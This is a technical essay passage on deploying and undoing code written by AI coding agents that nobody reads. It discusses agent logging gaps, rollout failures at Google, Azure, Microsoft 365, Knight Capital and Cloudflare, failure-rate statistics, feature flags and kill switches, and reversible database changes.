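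The agents logged errors much as people did, but where they differed on routine events, such as a completed operation, it was more often people who logged more. This could make wrong but plausible answers harder to trace, because they produce no error to log. For example, an engineer can use the logs to find out which customers paid an outdated price if the shop's program records each price with its age, but not if it records only failed requests.

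Explicit instructions did not reliably help. When the task description asked for a particular change to logging, the agents complied in 5 of 15 cases. When developers asked for added logs in general instruction files, the agents followed 3 of 36 requests, although they may not have seen all of these files. Both samples are too small to give a precise rate. People made 72.5 percent of the later repairs to the agents' logging, usually without commenting on the logging in the review. A team that doesn't read its code would have to do without most of those repairs or have agents make them.

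Traces are harder to get right than logs because the services have to work together. In January 2026, Quesma published a test of 14 models on 23 tasks in 11 programming languages. The models had to add tracing to programs of about 300 lines. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 29 percent of its attempts. Some of the code ran but produced misleading traces. In one task, a user searched successfully and then separately tried to open a result with an invalid code. Some models joined the two actions into a single trace, which would lead an engineer to think the search had failed partway through.

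Quesma's *Can AI instrument OpenTelemetry?*, the benchmark's results page, still lists the same leaders and no newer models, so the 29 percent is a poor guide to what current models can do. The failure is still instructive because code that compiles and sends traces can pass a superficial test even when the traces are wrong.

Ouatiti and colleagues suggest automatic rules that block code without adequate logging. Such a rule can confirm that a log line exists, but not that it records what an investigator will need. The shop needs an independent check to catch a mistaken assumption built into both the code and its alerts. For example, an accountant who has never seen the program can ask for a daily comparison between the delivery charges customers paid and the amounts the carrier will bill. That comparison would expose the outdated prices on the first day.

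## Latent defects that pass every stage of a rollout

A daily comparison exposes the shop's outdated delivery prices because the shop loses money on them every day. A latent defect has no effect until the conditions that trigger it occur, so a comparison can't reveal it before then. CrowdStrike's mismatch was on customers' machines for 142 days without a sign of trouble.

In three later outages at Google and Microsoft, the code or configuration that failed had already passed every stage of its rollout. Neither company attributes the outages to AI-written code, and Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of the latest one, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

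### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check customers' requests against policies, such as quotas on how much of a service a customer may use. Each region runs its own copy. Google added a feature to this program and released the new version region by region. The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. No such policies existed yet, so the new version did the same work as the old one and passed in every region. Google wrote in its incident report that the code that later failed "was never exercised during this rollout" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

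At about 17:45 UTC on 12 June, a policy of the right kind entered the database with some of its fields blank. Google had rolled out the faulty code in stages, but it manages quotas globally, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, followed a null pointer, and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

Google says the new code had no error handling for such a case and no feature flag. Ventrata (2025), a Google Cloud customer, gave its users a copy of the report, which says that a flag would have let Google turn the feature on gradually, starting with internal projects, and that "the issue would have been caught in staging".

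That claim holds only if Google had also given one of those internal projects a policy with a blank field while the flag was still off elsewhere. If it had turned the flag on region by region with only complete policies in the database, every region would have passed again, and the flag would have been on everywhere by the time the bad policy arrived. Error handling would have worked no matter when the policy arrived.

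Someone reading the code could have noticed the missing error handling before a bad policy exposed it. But Google Cloud requires a human review before a rollout begins, so at least one person had presumably approved this code without noticing the omission.

### Azure Front Door, October 2025

Both of Azure Front Door's October outages began with changes to customers' settings. Front Door converts these settings into an internal form called metadata and sends it to servers at more than 200 sites. Tiwari and colleagues describe a protection system called ConfigShield, which checks errors and response times at each stage of the rollout and rechecks the machines from the previous stage.

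On 7 October, a fault in the conversion produced metadata that the servers could not handle. ConfigShield, the staged rollout system, blocked it. Two days later, engineers clearing the stuck metadata by hand bypassed ConfigShield, and the metadata reached the next group of sites, where it triggered a latent defect. This reduced availability, mainly in Europe (by about 6 percent) and Africa (by about 16 percent).

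The outage of 29 October was different. Another sequence of settings changes, which two versions of the conversion software had handled, again produced bad metadata. This time it passed every check, because of the order in which a server does its work. Each server has a master process, which loads new settings, and several worker processes, which handle customers' traffic. The steps were as follows:

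1. The master loads the new settings.
2. The workers start using them for new requests.
3. The server reports success, and the rollout may continue.
4. Later, the master deletes the old settings from memory.

The defect was in the fourth step. Front Door counts how many processes are still using shared data so that it can delete the data when the count reaches zero. The bad metadata exposed an error in this counting only after the servers had reported success and the rollout had reached the whole network.

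ConfigShield keeps a "last known good" copy of the configuration for automatic rollback and updates it whenever a rollout finishes. The bad configuration had finished its rollout, so it became the copy that a rollback would restore. "Last known good" meant only that a configuration had passed the checks, which ended before the dangerous step began.

When a master crashed, the server's workers went down too. Recovery meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* (2025) lists at least one airline, an airport and a large telecommunications company among those affected. Microsoft blocked all changes to customers' settings until 5 November while it added safeguards. It has also given some of its own critical services a separate set of servers that run on day-old configuration, so delayed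 faults have a day to appear elsewhere first.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Connections to Microsoft's office services, including Outlook email and Teams calls and chat, pass through gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft began releasing a fix for an earlier problem on these servers. The rollout took several weeks, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Information Age, which obtained Microsoft's preliminary report, quotes the company as saying it saw no issues during the rollout either.

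The fix had introduced lock contention. A lock in a program lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, and if too many tasks need it, they queue.

Suppose each request needs 10 milliseconds of processor time and holds the lock for one of those milliseconds. The lock then limits the server to 1,000 requests a second, no matter how many processor cores it has. A server with four cores runs out of processor time at 400 requests a second, so it never reaches the lock's limit. A server with 64 cores has enough processor time for 6,400 requests a second, but if more than 1,000 arrive each second, the queue grows until the server runs out of memory.

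Microsoft had tested the gateway under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, according to a post by executive vice-president Charles Lamanna quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The mix of traffic in the labs also differed from the mix that caused the failure. More powerful test machines would have been a better guide, although engineers usually expect weaker machines to fail first.

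Three ordinary conditions came together on 12 November:

- At 01:07 UTC, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams traffic to switch automatically to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
- Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Microsoft first blamed an unrelated issue from the day before. Its final report, as described in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, instead says that Microsoft was deploying a new version of the service. One routine rollout thus helped to expose a defect that another had let through.
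- North American traffic approached its daily peak.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes this combination as within normal operating parameters. The lock example shows how each condition can be harmless by itself. Suppose a server normally handles 800 requests a second at the daily peak. If diverted traffic adds 10 percent, it handles 880. If 14 percent of the servers are missing instead, it handles 930. With both, it has to handle 1,023, which is over the limit of 1,000, and the queue starts to grow. Outside peak hours, the load might stay well below 1,000 even with both.

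The diverted Teams traffic ran for about 15 hours before the main outage, and in that time isolated servers failed in some regions. Widespread failures began at 16:20 UTC. The traffic system sent each failed server's connections to other servers, which had the same defect and now had more load. In the example, once one server in ten has stopped, each of the others has to handle 1,137 requests a second.

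Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the North American gateway servers had stopped responding. (The preliminary report gave this figure for the whole gateway.) Traffic then moved to other regions and overloaded servers there. Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of separate units to contain such a failure, but iTnews reports that the barriers between them failed because of "a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe.

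The disruption lasted until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), partly because Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change several months old. It affected government work in Australia, Japan and the United States. Jason Henderson, the Microsoft executive who runs the core of Microsoft 365, said it affected customers more than any other incident in Exchange Online's history.

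### The chance of seeing a rare fault

Google's defect could not have appeared during the rollout, because the code containing it never ran. Other faults can strike from the first minute but do so rarely. If a fault affects each request independently with probability p, one request escapes it with probability 1 − p, and n requests all escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

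Suppose a fault affects one request in a million, and a canary serves 100 requests a second for 30 minutes. The canary handles 180,000 requests, so it has about a 16 percent chance of triggering the fault even once, and the rollout most likely continues. If the full service handles 10,000 requests a second, the fault then occurs about 864 times a day.

The canary would need to serve about three million requests to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the fault at least once, which would take more than eight hours at the same rate.

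The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures. The usual method is to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the rate at which such a run has a 5 percent chance. For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Engineers can then say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3/n.

After 180,000 clean requests, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 60,000, which is 14,400 failures a day at 10,000 requests a second. For a harmless fault, the shop might accept one failure in 10,000. Establishing that would take 30,000 clean requests, which the canary would handle in five minutes.

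### When the use of a service changes

The limit applies only to requests like those the canary handled. A program's overall failure rate is a weighted sum over the kinds of request it receives:

p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here w is the share of requests of a given kind, and f is the probability that a request of that kind fails. If a kind never occurs, its w is zero, so its f could be 100 percent without affecting p.

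Suppose the shop's new version fails on every order that needs a customs form, but the shop delivers only within the country. After three million requests without a failure, the engineers estimate that the failure rate is below one in a million. Then the shop starts selling abroad, and foreign orders soon make up 2 percent of the total. The failure rate rises to 2 percent, 20,000 times that estimated limit, although nobody has changed the code. The estimate was correct, but only for the old mix of orders.

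Google's outage followed the same pattern. The program processed no policies with blank fields during the rollout, so a canary with a thousand times as much traffic would not have revealed the defect. A single such policy was enough to crash the program later.

At Microsoft, each request could be ordinary, because the probability of failure depended on how many arrived together. In the lock example, a server can handle 800 requests a second for years without anyone learning how it behaves at 1,023. Counting those years of requests as independent trials would give a tiny upper limit on the failure rate, which would be wrong as soon as the load rose. The formula's assumption that requests fail independently is also false, since a queue that delays one request delays those behind it.

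### What a failure-free period is worth

Operators often argue from time instead of counting requests. If a service has run for three months without failing, they expect it to run for another three. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how much confidence such a record can justify. If software has run for a time t without failing, and nobody has any other information about it, then:

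chance of running for a further time s without failure = t ÷ (t + s)

For another period of equal length, the chance is only one half.

In this calculation, the failure rate λ is unknown, and every possible rate is equally plausible at first. Software with rate λ survives for time t with probability e^(−λt), so a failure-free period of length t makes high rates less plausible and gives each rate a weight of t × e^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further time s is e^(−λs), and averaging this over all rates with these weights gives the formula.

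To be 95 percent sure that software will run for the next three months without failing, an operator would need a failure-free record 19 times as long, or nearly five years. This estimate assumes that failures occur at random at a constant rate, that the software and the way people use it stay the same, and that somebody notices every failure. If an online shop charged last year's delivery prices and nobody noticed, the software's record would still show no failures.

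Littlewood and Strigini's approach can take earlier evidence into account instead of starting from complete ignorance, which may seem too strict. In the simplest case, that evidence counts as an extra failure-free period, r. After a program has run for time t without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time s without failure becomes (r + t) ÷ (r + t + s). If engineers' knowledge of the program counts as nine months without failure, then after three actual months without failure, the chance of another three is 80 percent. A particular value for r is hard to justify. A team that has not read its code would have to base it on tests and on how similar changes had turned out.

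Frequent deployment also shortens t. Meta replaces its web platform every three hours, so no version gets more than about three hours of full operation. Most of the code is older than that, and its record still has some value, but a new line can make old code run under new conditions.

A thousand servers that run for three months add up to 250 years of operation, but Microsoft could count them this way only for faults that strike servers independently, such as a failing disk. The shift of Teams traffic and the daily peak affected many servers at once, so counting daily peaks is more realistic. Three months include about 65 of them on working days. By the 3/n rule, 65 peaks without an outage are still compatible with a risk of almost 5 percent at each peak, or about one outage a month.

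A record of small failures can also mislead. IBTimes UK reports that an internal memo relayed Lamanna's remark that the component involved had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". That record was evidence of how often small failures occurred, but it revealed little about whether the component could bring down most of a region, because that depended on how a failure spread from one server to the next.

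Butler and Finelli (1993) make a related argument about software that people's lives depend on, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aircraft designers may have to show that a critical system fails less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, they would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand.

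Butler and Finelli argue that designers can't avoid such long tests by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority output. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would very rarely fail together, but they argue that confirming this independence would take about as much testing as before. Programmers working separately can still make the same mistake, and so can coding agents, particularly if they are copies of one model.

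In the Microsoft outage, the spare gateway servers failed in the same way as the ones they replaced because they had the same defect, according to Teknófilo's *Por qué cayó Microsoft 365*. Microsoft also had a second gateway system of a different design. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved traffic to it and recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which could not move all of its traffic. A backup of a different design can be useful even if nobody can calculate how much it reduces the risk.

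### What longer bake times would have caught

If a rollout misses a fault because the fault takes time to appear, the obvious remedy is to wait longer at each step. This would probably have worked for Azure Front Door on 29 October. The new configuration caused the crash without any further trigger, so a long enough wait at the first sites would have revealed the problem before other sites received the change.

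Microsoft has lengthened the waits, but it has also made much of the waiting unnecessary. Servers now finish all processing of new settings, including the cleanup, before they report success. Tiwari and colleagues say each stage can now detect any fault from incompatible metadata within 10 seconds. For this kind of fault, moving the risky work ahead of the health check is better than guessing how long to wait.

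Waiting longer would not have helped Google, because the new code could have been in production for a year without running. Google needed to stage the policy as well. Releasing it to a single region first would have revealed the fault within minutes, because the program crashed as soon as it read the bad policy. Google would have had to accept that quotas differed briefly between regions.

No practical bake time would have caught the Microsoft 365 defect either, because the change had been live everywhere for more than three months when the defect surfaced. Waiting that long before the final step would also have left servers without the change, which Microsoft had written to fix a real problem.

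### What fault injection would have caught

Fault injection means deliberately creating conditions that might make a program fail, for example by sending it damaged data or switching off some of its machines. Engineers do this in a test environment or, with care, on part of the live system. They can make a condition that is rare in normal use occur in every test, without waiting for users to trigger it.

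Google's fault would have been easy to find this way. A fuzzer, a program that generates malformed inputs automatically, could have taken a valid policy for the new feature and blanked its fields one at a time, without anyone having to suspect a particular field. The same method works for unread code, because fuzzing requires a description of the input rather than an understanding of the program. But the input must reach the new code. Blanking fields in the older policies would not have run the faulty part.

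Azure Front Door's fault of 29 October was harder to trigger in testing. Real settings changes produced the bad metadata only in a particular sequence and across two versions of the conversion software. If customers can make 50 kinds of change, there are 125,000 possible sequences of three, before counting combinations of versions. A fuzzer can avoid most of this search by generating strange metadata and sending it directly to a server. Microsoft planned to complete such tests, and broader tests across versions, by February 2026. These tests would have caught the fault only if they had also kept the server running until it deleted its old settings.

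Microsoft also planned to run a similar test on every live server. A separate process called Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic, loads each new configuration before the master does. If it crashes, the master never receives that configuration. This should contain faults that appear when a server processes its settings, even if no fuzzer has triggered them before, but it would not contain faults that appear only under real traffic, like the one in Microsoft 365.

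ConfigShield had already caught the bad metadata, so neither longer bake times nor fault injection would have addressed the bypass on 9 October. Better fuzzing might have found the underlying defect earlier. Microsoft now requires manual cleanups to pass through the same stages and health checks as every other change.

For Microsoft 365, the result of a test would have depended on its details. An exercise that switched Teams to the other gateway during a quiet period would have passed, since the real switch caused no trouble for most of a day. An exercise that removed 14 percent of the servers on an ordinary day would probably have passed too. Testing every combination of such events would take far too long, and engineers would be reluctant to test the worst ones at the daily peak.

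A simpler test would have been to increase the load on one of the newest servers until it failed. In the lock example, the server would fail at 1,000 requests a second with more than four-fifths of its processor capacity unused, a clear sign that something other than processing power was limiting it. The engineers would have needed a many-core server and a realistic mix of traffic, which Microsoft's usual load tests lacked, but they would not have had to predict the Teams switch or the missing capacity.

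## Feature flags, kill switches and rollback: undoing a change

Some faults will get past every test and every stage of a rollout, so operators also need a way to undo a change. They can restore the previous version of the program, or leave the new version in place and switch off the faulty part. Switching off the part is usually faster, but only if someone has prepared for it in advance.

### How a flag decides

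Suppose the online shop puts its delivery-price cache behind a feature flag. At each checkout the program looks up the flag's rule, which might be "on for staff and for 5 percent of other customers". It then takes either the new path, through the cache, or the old path, to the carrier's server.

To keep each customer on the same path from one visit to the next, the program chooses the 5 percent with a hash function, which turns any text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The program joins the flag's name to the customer's number, giving a text such as "price-cache:48213", and hashes it. The last four digits of the resulting number assign the customer to one of 10,000 buckets. At 5 percent, customers in buckets 0 to 499 get the cache.

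When the shop raises the setting to 20 percent, the limit moves up to bucket 1,999. Everyone who had the cache keeps it, and another 15 percent of customers get it, without a new deployment. The text includes the flag's name so that each flag sorts customers differently. Otherwise, the same customers would be the first to try every new feature.

Each server keeps a copy of the rules in memory and refreshes it every few seconds. If the service that supplies the rules is down, a newly started server uses a default written into the code. "Off" is a sensible default for a new flag but a dangerous one for a flag that has been on for a year, because the server would run an old code path that nobody has used for months.

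A kill switch sets the limit to zero. Suppose the cache is on for 20 percent of a million daily customers and breaks one in twenty of their orders, so about seven checkouts fail each minute. If the switch takes ten seconds to reach every server, about one more checkout fails. If the shop has to reinstall the old version over the course of half an hour, up to 200 more fail. The switch also turns off only the cache, whereas a rollback undoes every change released in the same version.

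Changing a flag is fast but risky, because flag settings, like other configuration, often bypass the staged rollout. paddo observes that the fastest controls usually sit outside the code pipeline, where more people can use them and fewer people review the changes. If the shop's code spends a week in staged rollout and someone then moves the flag from 0 to 100 percent in one step, the cache still reaches everyone at once.

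### Stripe's 1,100 rollbacks

In its annual letter, the online payments company Stripe (2023) reports that it deployed its core payments APIs, which other companies' programs use to take payments, 5,978 times in 2022. In 1,100 cases, about 18 percent, the new version failed Stripe's "acceptance criteria" and the system rolled it back automatically.

A1 Engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter* describes how Stripe releases and undoes a change. The change goes to one production machine, then to 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 percent of traffic, while a program monitors 55,000 metrics. If the metrics look abnormal, the program takes the machines with the new code out of service and sends their traffic to machines running an older version. This is quick because the older version never stopped running. Once a rollout has reached every machine, the operator has to reinstall the old version.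 According to eFinancialCareers' *Stripe's meticulous coding process and the Collisons' peculiar peanut analogy*, Stripe also checks in a mock environment that it can both add and remove a change.

The 18 percent could mean that Stripe's checks stop many bad releases or that they stop many good ones. Stripe doesn't report what share of the rollbacks were false alarms. If the checks caught every bad version and wrongly failed 5 percent of the good ones, about 260 of the 1,100 rollbacks would have been false alarms. If they wrongly failed 15 percent, about 860 would have been, and only 240 of the year's deployments would have been bad. With 55,000 metrics, some false alarms are hard to avoid.

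Stripe puts the reliability of its APIs consistently above 99.999 percent, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. That is compatible with either reading, but it suggests that frequent automatic rollbacks can happen without disturbing customers much. An operator who can't tell a bad release from a noisy measurement can therefore reasonably reverse both. The figures predate Stripe's coding agents, which Stripe says write changes from start to finish for people to review, so they don't measure how often agents' changes have to be reversed.

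Slack's *deploy safety* describes how the company, which makes a workplace chat program, introduced automatic rollback gradually. Slack spent one quarter on automatic monitoring and another on alerts that prompted engineers to roll back by hand. This let it confirm that the alerts matched real harm to customers before it automated the rollback. Many of the automatic rollbacks limited the effect on customers to less than ten minutes.

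### Ten flags, 1,024 programs

Each flag doubles the number of ways a program can run. Ten independent flags allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. Tests usually cover a handful of these, such as all flags off and all flags on.

Suppose one flag turns on the shop's cache and another lets customers pay in euros. The agent that wrote the cache stored each price without its currency, because the shop had only one. The agent that added euros had no reason to look at the cache. Each feature works without the other, but with both on, a delivery that costs £4.99 can appear as €4.99.

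A staged release is poor at finding such faults. With both flags at 1 percent, only one customer in 10,000 has both features. When the shop compares customers who have the cache with those who don't, the fault affects only 1 percent of the first group and is easy to miss. If both flags later reach 50 percent, a quarter of all customers have both features.

Testers can cover every pair of flags with few tests. For ten flags, six well-chosen combinations are enough to try each pair in all four settings (both off, both on, and each on without the other). Testers need a list of the flags to choose these combinations, but they don't need to understand the code. The tests can still miss faults that occur only when three flags have particular settings.

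The number of flag combinations falls only when someone deletes a flag along with the code path it no longer uses. Teams put this off because a flag that has been at 100 percent for months does no visible harm. Meanwhile, the old path stays in the program as the code around it changes.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a large American stock broker, lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute fault. In its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss to an old flag. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

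Knight's order router filled each customer order (the parent) by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges. It contained Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, so nothing would stop it from sending child orders if it ran again.

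In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, so an order with the flag set to "yes" would start the new function instead.

Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. The staging could not expose the mistake, because no orders used the flag until the new trading programme began on 1 August. That morning seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Knight made four million trades from 212 customer orders. It ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and about $3.15 billion in shares sold.

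Knight then tried a rollback. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, leaving the previous version, which still contained Power Peg. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes" for the new code, but the old code treated that as a signal to run Power Peg, so the seven servers began to do what the eighth was doing.

Much simpler measures could have prevented or limited the loss. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Comparing version numbers across the eight servers would have shown that one was different. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no program stopped trading when the account passed it. Disconnecting the router from the market would have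 stopped the trades even if nobody knew the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when engineers should do this.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). People wrote all of Knight's code, years before coding agents existed. But by 2012 Power Peg was much like unread code, because it was on live servers and nobody at Knight had checked whether it still worked. A team can reduce this risk with two rules that a machine can enforce. The first forbids reusing a flag's name, and the second forbids giving a flag a new purpose in the same release that deletes its old one.

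### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

A kill switch is also code, and it may run for the first time when someone needs it. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when engineers used a kill switch on a tool that no customer depended on (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory and inspects it for attacks. To catch this attack, engineers were gradually rolling out an increase in that amount from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. During the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool, so they turned it off with a kill switch, using a configuration system that reached every server within seconds.

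The firewall works through a list of rules, each with an action such as "block" or "log". The action "execute", which the testing tool used, runs a second list of rules. Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code still tried to store the second list's results in a place that existed only if the rule had run. The program stopped with an error, and visitors got an error page instead of the website.

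The fault affected customers who used both Cloudflare's older traffic-handling program and its standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare served. The setting went out at 08:47 UTC, and automatic alerts had fired by 08:50. Engineers reversed it at 09:11, and all traffic was back a minute later. The reversal worked as fast as a kill switch should, but engineers made it only after almost all of the 25-minute outage had passed.

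The bug had been in the code for many years, but Cloudflare's newer program, written in Rust, did not have it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that customers would want a company like Cloudflare to protect them against a new vulnerability, and that a system built to improve reliability caused the damage.

One short test of the switch for each kind of action would have found the bug. The engineers also didn't need the switch's speed, because the testing tool was doing no harm and they could have turned it off one group of servers at a time. Operators can give a kill switch both a gradual and an instant mode, and keep the instant one for emergencies. They can also test every switch occasionally, on a few machines on a quiet day.

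### Where the agent put the switch

paddo warns that a switch helps only if somebody wired it in beforehand, because adding one in the middle of an outage takes the very deployment that the operator wants to avoid. FlagShark, which sells a tool for finding old flags, recounts an example from 2020. Many phone apps contain a package of Facebook's code, for instance to let people log in with a Facebook account. On 6 May a change to Facebook's settings made the package crash, and apps such as Spotify and TikTok crashed with it as they started. Their developers could only wait about two hours for Facebook to reverse the change. Some of them then put a flag of their own in front of Facebook's package. When a similar failure came on 10 July, they switched the package off and their apps kept working.

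When no human has read the code, an agent has chosen where the flag goes. Suppose the shop asks for a flag around the delivery-price cache, and the agent puts it around the step that reads a stored price but not the step that saves one. Turning the flag off fixes out-of-date prices, because the program goes back to requesting them from the carrier. But it doesn't help if the servers are running out of memory, because the program keeps saving prices that it no longer reads. The engineer on duty would turn the flag off, see memory use still climbing, and might well conclude that the cache was not to blame.

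The shop can check whether the flag covers the whole change without reading the code. It can deploy the new version to a canary with the flag off for everyone and compare it with the old version. If the flag covers the whole change, the two should behave alike. A count of saved prices, which should stay at zero, would reveal the misplaced flag within a minute, though a slow memory leak might take days to show. The shop should also turn the flag on and off again under real traffic, because a program that has never used the cache may behave differently from one that has just stopped using it.

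### What stays done

Turning off a change prevents further harm but doesn't reverse what the change has already done. After the orders stopped, Knight still held the unwanted shares that caused its loss. Most of the effects below appear on paddo's list of changes that can't be undone.

| Effect | What a switch or rollback achieves | What is left to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted database column | Nothing, and the old version fails when it looks for the column | Restore a backup and re-enter what changed since |
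| Money moved | No further wrong payments | Refund or collect the difference |
| Emails and messages sent | No further messages | Send a correction |
| Data shown to the wrong person | No further leaks | Warn those affected and replace exposed passwords |
| Faulty app on customers' phones | Nothing, unless the app has a flag that the operator can set remotely | Publish a new version and wait for people to install it |
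| Wrong content copied to caches | The source is right again | Clear the copies or wait for them to expire |

Correcting a wrong payment takes a second transaction, and paddo advises writing the code for it before anyone needs it. Suppose the shop has overcharged 40,000 customers and writes a refund program during the incident. If the program stops halfway and someone restarts it from the beginning, 20,000 people are refunded twice. A careful program attaches the order number to each refund and skips any order that has already been refunded. An agent can write such a program in minutes, but if nobody reads it and it goes wrong, the shop will have a second set of wrong payments to correct.

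A team that doesn't read its code can at least sort changes by what they can do. An automatic rule can find any change that contains a command to delete a column or a call to the bank or email service, and hold it until a person has read it. The rule won't catch every leak of private data, because an ordinary line of code can show a page to the wrong customer.

### Add first, remove later

Engineers can largely make database changes reversible, unlike the other irreversible kinds of change, by adding the new form of the data, running both forms for a while, and removing the old one last. Suppose the shop stores delivery prices in pounds and wants to store them in pence.

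1. Add an empty column for pence. It has to accept blanks, because the running version will go on saving orders without filling it.
2. Deploy a version that writes both columns and still reads pounds.
3. When every machine has that version, fill in the pence for older orders and check that the two columns agree.
4. Use a flag to switch reading from pounds to pence, first for a few customers. Keep writing both.
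5. After some weeks without trouble, stop writing pounds.
6. Later, delete the pounds column.

The shop can return to the original version at any time until the end of step 4, because every order still has a price in pounds. After step 5, new orders have no price in pounds, so the shop would have to calculate those prices from the pence before returning. After step 6, the original version would crash. Step 3 has to wait until the rollout finishes, because machines still on the old version would keep adding orders with no price in pence.

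The sequence would take a month or more at Amazon's pace of four or five business days per rollout. An agent given the task "store prices in pence" can take a shortcut by converting the column and changing all the code in a single pull request. Every test will pass, because the tests run one version at a time on a fresh database. But the shortcut fails during the rollout, when both versions use the live database, and again if the shop tries to roll back. The shop could automatically reject any pull request that changes or deletes a column in the same step as the code that uses it.

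### Why an old change is hard to remove

A change is easiest to reverse in its first hours and can be much harder to reverse later. In the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, the company's normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a gateway change that had been live for more than three months.

Suppose the shop merges 50 changes every working day. Three months after a faulty change went live, about 3,250 others have followed it. The shop can restore the version from before the faulty change, but it loses all the later work, including security fixes, and the old version may not be able to read data that newer versions have written. It can instead remove only the faulty change, but the resulting program has never run before, so it needs its own tests and staged rollout.

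Removing one change works only if nothing later depends on it. If each later change has a one in a thousand chance of depending on it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ after n changes. That is about 5 percent after one day and 96 percent after three months. If a later change edited the same lines, the tools report a conflict and stop. Sometimes, though, the program still builds but a later feature is missing something it relied on. People who wrote the later changes might remember the dependency. If agents wrote them and nobody read them, the shop has to rely on its tests to find it.

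The prepared tools don't go back that far either. Operators usually keep only the last few versions ready to install, because most rollbacks happen within days. The machines that ran the old version will have long since been switched to other software.

A flag can keep a change reversible for longer, provided the old path still works. The shop could leave 1 percent of customers on the old path for several months, so that it runs every day and an error there would set off an alarm. Those customers would also serve as a lasting control group. But the shop would have to maintain both paths for as long as it kept the flag. Serving 1 percent of customers also would not test whether the old path could handle all of them. If the cache had cut calls to the carrier by 90 percent and the shop had since moved to a cheaper contract with a lower limit on calls, switching the cache off would immediately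 overload the connection.

When neither a flag nor a rollback will work, operators fix forward: they write a new change to repair the fault while the faulty version keeps running. This requires a person or an agent to find out what is wrong with the code, whereas reversing a change requires knowing only which change to reverse.

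## Finding and repairing the fault when nobody knows the code

Turning off the delivery-price cache stops the harm but slows the online shop's checkout, so someone has to find the fault in the cache before turning it on again. If the fault is months old and no rollback reaches back that far, they have to find it while customers are still affected.

### From the alert to the repair

Suppose the checkout servers start running out of memory. Each server drops its customers' checkouts as it restarts, and an alert wakes the engineer on duty.

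An engineer sees that memory use has climbed steadily for nine days, starting with a rollout that contained 50 changes. She installs half of the changes on a spare server, checks whether memory use grows, and repeats the test on half of the remaining suspects. After six trials she has traced the problem to the cache, so far without needing to know how the program works.

A snapshot of the memory shows millions of stored prices. The code keeps a separate price for each combination of postcode and weight in grams, so a parcel of 1,204 grams can't reuse the price for 1,203. Only someone who knows that carriers charge by weight band would see that as a fault. The engineer also finds that the code never deletes a price.

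Several repairs would silence the alert. She could limit the cache to 100,000 prices and delete the least-used ones first, or she could delete every price after a day. Only the second would also stop the shop from charging an outdated price after the carrier raises its tariff, but nothing in the alert gives her a reason to prefer it.

| Step | Question | Does it take an idea of how the program should behave? |
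| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | What is failing, and since when? | Only the idea already built into the alert |
| Suspected change | Which change started it? | Very little |
| Mechanism | How does the change cause the failure? | Yes, to tell a fault from normal operation |
| Repair | What should the program do instead? | Yes, including facts about the business that the code doesn't contain |

### Naur's argument

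Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, calls the knowledge needed for the last two steps the program's theory. He argues that programmers' main work is building this theory and that the program's text is secondary. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person has a theory of an activity if they can not only do it but also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is written that way.

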